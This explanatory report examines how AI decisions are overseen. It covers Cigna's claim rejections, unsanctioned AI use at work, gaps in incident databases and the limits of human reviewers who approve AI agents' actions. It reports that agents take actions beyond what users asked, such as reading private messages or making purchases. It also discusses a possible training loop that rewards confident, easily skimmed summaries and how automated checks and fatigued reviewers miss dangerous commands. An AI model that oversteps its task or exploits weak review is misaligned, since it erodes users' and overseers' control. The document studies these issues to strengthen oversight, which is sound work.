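Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology for matching codes, involved no AI, and sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. The timing matters because a patient with an unexpected bill is in less danger than one who can't have an operation. But the billed patient may still have to pay hundreds of dollars that the insurer owes.

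A quick signature may have done little harm if the software was usually right, but the public evidence doesn't show what share of the rejections were wrong. Patients could appeal, but Cigna had estimated that only about 5% would. If, say, 10% of the 300,000 rejections were mistakes and 5% of those patients appealed, Cigna would learn of about 1,500 of its 30,000 mistakes.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to go ahead, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

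California also passed a law, in force since January 2025, that bars health insurers from leaving decisions about medical necessity to AI alone. A doctor or another qualified professional must make any denial and consider the patient's own circumstances. The law doesn't set a minimum time per case. To enforce it, a regulator could start by checking how many claims each doctor closed and how long it took, the same kind of data that exposed Cigna's practice.

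### AI tools the employer doesn't know about

Cigna knew it was using PxDx, but employees also use AI tools that their employer never chose and may not know about. Much of the published evidence comes from companies that sell software to detect such use, and these companies have an interest in making the problem look large.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. About two-thirds said they had relied on its output without checking that it was accurate, and more than half said they had hidden their use or presented AI-written work as their own. The study is not fully independent, because the researchers worked with KPMG, a consultancy that sells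 advice on AI. The answers were also self-reported, and some people may not have admitted to breaking a rule.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) uses large Danish surveys of workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could easily affect, including teachers, journalists and accountants. When employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% of workers used them, compared with 47% when employers did not. An employer that has not introduced AI therefore can't assume that its staff are working without it. The 47% figure isn't a measure of rule-breaking, because employers that didn't encourage chatbots had not necessarily forbidden them.

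Neither study measures the resulting harm. Most of this use is probably trivial, such as correcting the grammar in an email. But the same free chatbot can help an accountant interpret a tax rule or a manager decide whom to dismiss, and the employer would have no record of either. A ban may make this worse by giving staff a reason to hide their AI use. An anonymous survey of which tasks staff use AI for would cost a firm very little and would give managers a first list of uses to assess.

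## Can incident reports show where oversight is missing?

Researchers and policymakers use several public collections of AI incidents to judge what goes wrong and how often. A failure can enter a collection only after somebody notices it, and even then it may never become known outside the hospital or office where it happened. People probably notice fewer failures where there is little oversight, so sending reviewers where the collections show the most trouble may overlook the places where oversight is missing.

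### How a failure becomes a record

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit news articles about incidents that they happen to come across, though some search for cases or set up alerts. They also send in court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors then decide whether the material describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system.

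The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that takes its cases entirely from news outlets. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then go through about 1,000 AI-related events a day. They label an event an incident if AI led to harm and a hazard if it plausibly could, and they discard the rest. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

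The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses the hazard label broadly. Its entries from September 2026 include a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and a dispute over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. It collects no cases of its own, so it lacks any incident that the database's volunteers missed.

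These methods produce very different totals. By 21 September 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697. The OECD monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards that month, ten times as many. In the spring, more than a third of the OECD monitor's entries were hazards.

Duplicates explain part of the gap. The OECD's software groups articles that appear within about four days of an event, so a lawsuit or a long analysis published later can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories.

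A single entry can also cover many harms. The same search found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and a language model estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the estimated harms came from two entries about chatbot use in general.

### Why 1,000 harms can leave one record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of filters. The harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognise that AI was involved. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. The biases at these stages multiply. With the filters grouped into three, the arithmetic is:

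recorded incidents = harms × chance that someone notices × chance that a noticed harm is reported × chance that a reported harm is recorded

Suppose a famous chatbot and a little-known tool that scores loan applications each cause 1,000 harms a year.

| | Famous chatbot | Obscure loan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that someone notices | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that a noticed harm is reported | 40% | 10% |
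| Chance that a reported harm is recorded | 50% | 20% |
| Expected records | 100 | 1 |

The chatbot looks 100 times as harmful as the loan tool, although no single chance differs between them by more than a factor of ten. If the harms are independent, there is also a 37% probability that the loan tool will have no records, and a regulator could then easily conclude that it was safe.

If a newspaper investigated the loan tool and raised the chance of noticing a harm to 50%, the expected number of records would rise from one to ten, even though the tool had not become worse. To estimate the number of harms from the number of records, a researcher would need all three chances, which are rarely available.

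### What a 55% rise could mean

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which covers Stanford University's AI Index. TechRound puts the 2025 count at 346. The figures are not final, since the database keeps adding cases to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. Of the 108 incidents added to the database between November 2025 and January 2026, one dated from 2020, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026.

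A 55% rise in incident reports could have several explanations. Harm might have risen by 55% while nothing else changed. People might have used AI twice as much while each use became 22% less likely to cause harm. Or the amount of harm might have stayed the same while the chance of someone noticing it rose from 20% to 31%.

Reporting habits can push the count of incidents in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while journalists may stop covering failures that have become routine. It says that underreporting probably has a much larger effect. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention. This suggests that some of the rise in its count comes from growth in AI coverage generally, though the share could also fall because companies announced more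 products.

The OECD's older records show an even steeper rise. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) counts an average of 12.0 incidents a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 95.9 a month afterwards. (The paper calls this a 4.6-fold increase, but its figures give an eightfold one.) ChatGPT brought AI to many more users and made it a much bigger news story, and the count alone can't show how much of the rise came from each.

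Other data can sometimes show where oversight is missing. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots, and how many of those conversations got a bad response. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of how many people use each company's chatbot. Bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the number of conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

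These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. Still, the estimates show how little the databases contain. After the researchers removed duplicates, the OECD monitor had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Most bad responses do not lead to an injury, and newspapers usually have nothing to report unless one does.

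### Whose incidents are missing?

The United States accounts for nearly half the records in two collections. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public repository, were American, compared with 6.5% from Britain and 5.9% from China. The American share of the older OECD records was 48%.

Some of this is probably real, since American companies make many of the most widely used AI products. But Britain had more recorded incidents than China, which has about 20 times as many people and a large AI industry. Language is a likely reason. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that almost all the articles people submit to the AI Incident Database are in English. Often a single prolific contributor supplies many of the articles about an incident. One said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting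 or they ran out of time.

A search of local news in Kosovo shows how much an incident database can miss. While following reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, Daniel Atherton of the AI Incident Database began searching back through local news for cases that had received little attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 incidents the database added from May through July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Kosovo almost certainly doesn't have a tenth of the world's AI incidents, and a similar search might well turn up a dozen cases in many other small countries.

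The records also concentrate on a few companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that Tesla, Facebook and Google were the most common deployers in the AI Incident Database, with 39, 36 and 28 incidents. The deployer was unknown in 23 cases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and US companies' disclosures to investors, found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any listed company except Google's owner, Alphabet. It warns that press-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Neither study adjusts for how many people use each company's products. The counts depend partly on how prominent a company is, so they are a poor test of whether oversight follows prominence or risk.

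Companies know about many failures that never reach a public database. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies. The AI Incident Database placed only 11 of its 148 new incidents in its agents and cybersecurity category. The comparison is loose because most of the companies' incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. But the public learned of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, only because Anthropic reported it.

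Some harms rarely make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that its sources favour sudden, alarming events that may end up in court. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never go through a single event that a journalist could report. Every account in the collection also came from someone other than a child, such as a reporter, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit.

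Victims of cyberattacks often have reasons to keep quiet. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, and 201 by just one. Since most had only one publisher, there are probably many other attacks that nobody has reported.

### Do experts agree on how serious an incident is?

Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to use for triage without a way to rank them by severity. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes an MIT pilot that tested whether language models could do this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents. They classified each by severity, cause, EU risk level, and broad and narrower types of risk, then settled their disagreements by discussion. MIT compared their classifications with those of eight models.

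The reviewers often disagreed about severity. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on EU risk level was higher, at 0.56. Two organisations that used the same reports to pick the most serious incidents could therefore produce quite different lists.

Several models did at least as well as this human baseline on severity, cause and broad type of risk. EU risk level was much harder to classify, and four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' final answers less than expected by chance. After MIT clarified its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications.

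That result is encouraging but weak, because MIT tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. Three of the classifications had only one rating per incident, so changing a single answer moved the share of matching ratings by ten percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because MIT scored them against answers that two people had agreed on after discussion, while the human baseline came from two people working alone. Agreed answers should contain fewer careless mistakes, which makes them easier to match. MIT plans a larger study with separate incidents for testing.

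### When companies have to report

Mandatory reporting can capture cases that no newspaper covers. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in their most reliable class of evidence. For some fleets, researchers can also calculate crashes per mile instead of only counting crashes, because they have good mileage figures. Waymo, for example, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles.

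The company that files an incident report also decides what goes into it. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. An OECD entry from September 2026, written by AI from news reports, describes federal findings that Tesla had withheld important data about two fatal crashes.

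Honest companies can also file very different numbers of reports. NHTSA warns that some cars automatically send crash data to their maker, while other makers may learn of a crash only if a driver complains. A carmaker with better monitoring may therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

Medical device reports have a different weakness, which is that many contain too little information to show whether AI contributed to a problem. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with their devices. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%), but couldn't tell in another 148 (34%). A nurse who reports a wrong reading may not know whether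 a model, a sensor or a loose cable caused it, so requiring a report doesn't ensure that it identifies the cause.

The EU AI Act will extend mandatory reporting to many more uses. Under Article 73, companies must tell national authorities about serious incidents involving high-risk systems, generally within 15 days of learning about them, or within ten if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies will have little to report under Article 73 until the Act's rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025.

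Mengesha and colleagues doubt these duties will add much to public knowledge. The authorities that receive the reports do not have to combine or publish them, and the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. A benefits system that underpaid 10,000 people by £20 a month might never produce a reportable incident. California's law and, from 2027, New York's do not require public disclosure. They cover only a few leading developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

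### Questions that counts can answer

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. If police arrest the wrong person because of a false facial recognition match, other forces that use similar software have good reason to check their own cases, even if the error is rare. Detailed reports can also show which safeguard failed, and testers can use them to design new tests.

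Incident counts can give a minimum for how much harm has occurred, once somebody has removed duplicates and cases in which nobody was hurt. They can sometimes also show a trend. If a database misses 90% of a type of harm every year, a doubling of its records still means the harm has doubled. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare one year with the next, but the comparison works only if reporting habits stay stable, and a famous lawsuit or one energetic editor can change those habits within months.

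Incident counts can't show how often a system fails, whether it is riskier than another system, or whether an area with no records is safe. An organisation that wants to know these things about its own system needs to check a random sample of outputs, using reviewers who can recognise a failure. Sampling works badly for very rare disasters, though. If a system causes a death once in ten million uses, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none, and an incident report may be the only warning.

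## How reliable is the review that does take place?

A reviewer prevents harm only if they notice that something is wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1940s, in tasks such as watching a dial, flying a simulated plane and reading X-rays. They have found that even trained people miss a lot. Recent tests of people who supervise AI agents suggest that they can miss even more.

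### Rare targets and long shifts

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a tendency called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, much as a guard searches an X-ray of a suitcase. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

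Later experiments from the same laboratory suggest that when targets are rare, people become more inclined to answer that nothing is there, even though they are no worse at telling a target from other objects. This usually keeps the total number of mistakes low, since someone who never reports a tool is right 99% of the time when only one picture in 100 contains one. But it is a poor strategy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

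Some of the misses may have been slips of the hand. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But the effect also appeared in a hospital. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to radiologists' normal work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

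Someone reading a pharmacy chatbot's answers might see one dangerous dose among thousands of correct ones, so their task is closer to the radiologists' normal work than to the special session.

Attention also fades with time, even if targets are equally common throughout a shift. In the late 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply within the first half hour and stayed low, according to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). A reviewer's daily average can therefore hide a drop from good work in the first few minutes to poor work for the rest of the shift.

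### Too many alarms, too much trust

Software can alert reviewers to possible problems, but people stop taking warnings seriously when most are unnecessary, a problem known as alert fatigue. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during the same patient's visit.

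Many alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined overrides in outpatient care and judged about half of them appropriate, which still left many cases in which the doctor should probably have followed the alert.

Automation bias is the opposite mistake, in which people trust software too much. They may accept a wrong suggestion, or fail to act because the software gave no warning. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to point out, while people without the aid missed 3%, according to the same blog post.

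Expertise only partly protects reviewers against automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. A hospital that counted these radiologists as an independent check on the AI would have overestimated how many of its errors they would catch.

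### When an AI agent asks for permission

AI agents combine all these conditions. An agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and a user can face dozens of these requests in one session, nearly all of them harmless. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of such requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task.

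Approving 97% of requests could be reasonable, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one request in 1,000 were dangerous. To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request, but the command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

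Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fading attention could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve things from the start.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and developers may be more careful with real projects. But even if developers were three times as good at spotting danger, they would still approve about 59% of the dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of constant confirmation requests, but points out that the automated check would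 still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

People did much better in an experiment where problems were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions. The low-prevalence effect could explain part of the gap between this result and Anthropic's. But Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of each action, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command.

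Users can't make a good decision if an approval request doesn't tell them what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

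Many developers who carefully review an agent's code pay less attention to the actions it takes while writing that code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even a careful code review could miss it.

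Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The sample was not representative, and the developers described their own habits, which they may have remembered too favourably.

Repeated approval doesn't necessarily show trust. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that time pressure and the importance of the task also affected how closely participants checked. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user who keeps clicking "yes" may be tired. If the software then stops asking, decisions the user made while tired become permanent.

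### How approval changes with experience

Users give agents more freedom as they get used to them. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%.

People who review agents' finished code also approve more of it over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

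Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation for the rise in approval of agent-written code. Approval rose mainly with a reviewer's own experience, not with the date. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents were updated during the study and the researchers had no direct measure of quality, so reviewers may have been responding to better code. The fall in comments fits either explanation, since reviewers would also have less to say about code with fewer mistakes.

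### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) attribute poor review more to the demands on users than to carelessness. Users have to judge each of the agent's steps while pursuing their own goals, and the agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than they can read them. They therefore rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

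The second part of the argument is that the more work an agent does, the less the user practises it and the harder it becomes for them to recognise a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing when something important is missing.

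Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then check even less, and their approval would become a worse guide for the next round of training. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing. They don't expect better explanations to solve the problem, because users rarely study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

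In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. Fewer interventions can also accompany better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

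Users also intervened often in the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), interrupting the agent or pushing back on its response after about half of their prompts.

But pushing back on poor work is different from catching a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often to complain that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users notice these problems because they interfere with the task. A leaked password may not, so even an attentive user could easily miss it.

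Reviewers also have to step in before the damage is permanent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for software developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that most mistakes can be corrected later. Even an expert who watches closely may be too late to prevent an irreversible action unless the agent has to ask first.

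### What automated screens send to reviewers

Software doesn't get tired, but it also struggles with rare cases. The formula for a screen's precision shows how much depends on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + ((1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)]

The table shows what happens when a screen with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate checks a million cases.

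| Base rate | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The screen is equally good in every row. A vendor that tested it on data in which half the cases were bad could truthfully report 99% precision, but for a customer with one bad case in 10,000, more than 99% of the flags would be false.

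In the last row, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to about 1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would increase it to 47%. When failures are rare, reducing false alarms therefore improves the reviewers' queue much more than slightly raising recall.

About one in 112 of those flags would be a bad case. This is far better than one in 10,000, but targets were about as rare in Wolfe's hardest condition, where volunteers missed 30% of them. If the reviewers also missed 30%, they and the screen would together catch 63% of the bad cases (0.9 × 0.7).

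Screens also make different mistakes about different groups of people. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 on four English-language datasets. On a dataset of mostly indirect hate speech, Google's Perspective service wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. On a dataset of online comments, another Google service missed only 1.8% of hateful texts but wrongly flagged 58.4% of harmless ones.

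The researchers found that the services too often flagged harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as texts that argued against hate. In one test, the second Google service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as harmful. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. Most services also often missed hate against disabled people.

A reviewer who reads only flagged posts can correct false alarms but never sees the hateful posts that the screen missed. A company that measured only how often reviewers overturned flags might conclude that its screen worked well for disabled users, because few posts about them reached reviewers.

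Half the texts in each dataset were hateful, so a much larger share of the services' flags would be wrong on an ordinary social network. Amazon's service caught about 92% of hateful online comments in the test data and wrongly flagged 7.5% of harmless ones, so about 92% of the comments it flagged were hateful. If only one post in 345 were hateful, the average rate in the 2022 Twitter data, that share would fall to about 3%. These services may have improved since 2024. Hartmann and colleagues tested only English, but they note that earlier studies often found moderation software to be worse in other languages, and the Twitter audit found the same for Arabic and Turkish.

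### Do the proposed remedies work?

The evidence is strongest for planted test cases, at least as a way to measure review. Airports already use them, with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's 97% approval rate revealed little about whether users were paying attention, but planting one command per tester showed how much the testers missed.

Planted cases may also make reviewers better. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of practice, in which targets were common and volunteers learned about every mistake, helped the volunteers stay more accurate when targets became rare again. Several other attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect had failed. This was a laboratory task with pictures, and the benefit may be smaller for people who review long conversations or computer code.

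A useful test needs a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The planted errors also have to resemble real failures, or the test will overstate the reviewer's detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break or retraining, but they warn that employers could misuse the monitoring to judge staff performance.

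The evidence for limiting workload is more mixed. Mackworth's results and the drop after 50 requests in Anthropic's study suggest that shorter sessions would help. In Yan's experiment, however, people who got fewer requests were no more careful. When automated review cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, participants blocked 54% of the actions that overstepped the task, compared with 60% when they had to approve each action individually.

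A third group in the experiment could set rules in advance that allowed or forbade types of action, such as spending money, or required the assistant to ask first. They got about 11 requests each but blocked only 40% of the overstepping actions. Most of their rules (114 of 140) required the assistant to ask, and when it did, they approved 67% of the overstepping actions, compared with 46% in the group with automated review and 40% in the group that had to decide on every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes on average, which was probably too short for them to get very tired, so the experiment is weak evidence about an eight-hour shift. A limit on cases per hour would at least prevent sign-offs as quick as Cigna's 1.2-second rejections.

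A second review can help a lot if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 30% of the bad cases, only 9% get past both. The gain can be much smaller, as Anthropic's figures show. Its automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), although they refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

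People tend to agree with a judgement they have already read, so a second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer. Adding a second review catches more harmful outputs if either reviewer alone can stop one, but fewer if either alone can let one through, as under Meta's cross-check system.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, as do Mitchell and colleagues, but neither group tested it. Rotation would make sense if habit leads reviewers to approve more. It could backfire if it replaced people who know a system's typical mistakes with people who don't. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An organisation could test rotation cheaply by planting the same errors before and after a change of reviewers.

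Some evidence beyond the tester study also supports leaving routine approvals to software. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, and an AI model graded the harm, so the check may not have caused the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

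## How should a fixed amount of review be divided?

Planted errors and better screens can make each review more reliable, but an organisation with a fixed number of reviewer hours still has to choose which cases reviewers should see. If it wants to prevent as much harm as possible, it can follow a simple rule, but few organisations have the numbers needed to apply it.

### The expected harm rule

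A review prevents harm only if the case is a failure and the reviewer catches and stops it in time. Some reviews also take longer than others, so the useful figure is the harm prevented per minute:

value of a review = (failure probability × harm × chance that the review catches and stops the failure) ÷ review time

Reviewers should next take the case where this value is highest. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on a low-value case while a higher-value case of the same length goes unread, swapping the two would prevent more harm in the same time. When cases differ in length, this order is only roughly optimal, because a long case may not fit in the time left at the end of a shift.

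Search theorists found a very similar rule in the 1960s. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes the problem of finding an object hidden in one of several boxes as quickly as possible, when a searcher may look in the right box and still miss it. The searcher should next open the box with the highest chance of success per minute, then update the odds. If two boxes are equally likely and each look has a 50% chance of finding the object, one failed look in the first box leaves a one-third chance that the object is there, so the second box becomes the better choice. Reviewers who keep finding nothing in one place should likewise lower their estimate of the chance that there is something to find there.

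In an invented example, a company can afford 1,000 reviews a day. Each review takes the same amount of time, and reviewers catch and stop 80% of the failures in the work they review. The company runs a flagship assistant, a tool that writes letters about welfare benefits, and a set of coding agents.

| Stream | Outputs or actions a day | Share that are bad | Harm per failure | Total harm | Harm prevented per review |
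|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship assistant | 100,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 0.004 |
| Benefits letters | 2,000 | 3% | 10 | 600 | 0.24 |
| Coding agents | 20,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 2,000 | 0.08 |

Reviewing one benefits letter prevents 60 times as much harm as reviewing one flagship answer. The coding agents cause the most harm in total, but so many of their actions are harmless that reviewing one action prevents only a third as much harm as reviewing one letter.

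| How the company divides its reviews | Flagship | Letters | Coding | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By prominence | 900 | 50 | 50 | 19.6 |
| By traffic | 820 | 16 | 164 | 20.2 |
| By each stream's total harm | 161 | 194 | 645 | 98.8 |
| Highest value only | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 240 |
| Highest value, with a minimum of 50 for each stream | 50 | 900 | 50 | 220.2 |

Reviewing only letters prevents more than twice as much harm as dividing reviews by total harm. If the company could do 2,500 reviews, it should read all 2,000 letters first and use the other 500 on the coding agents.

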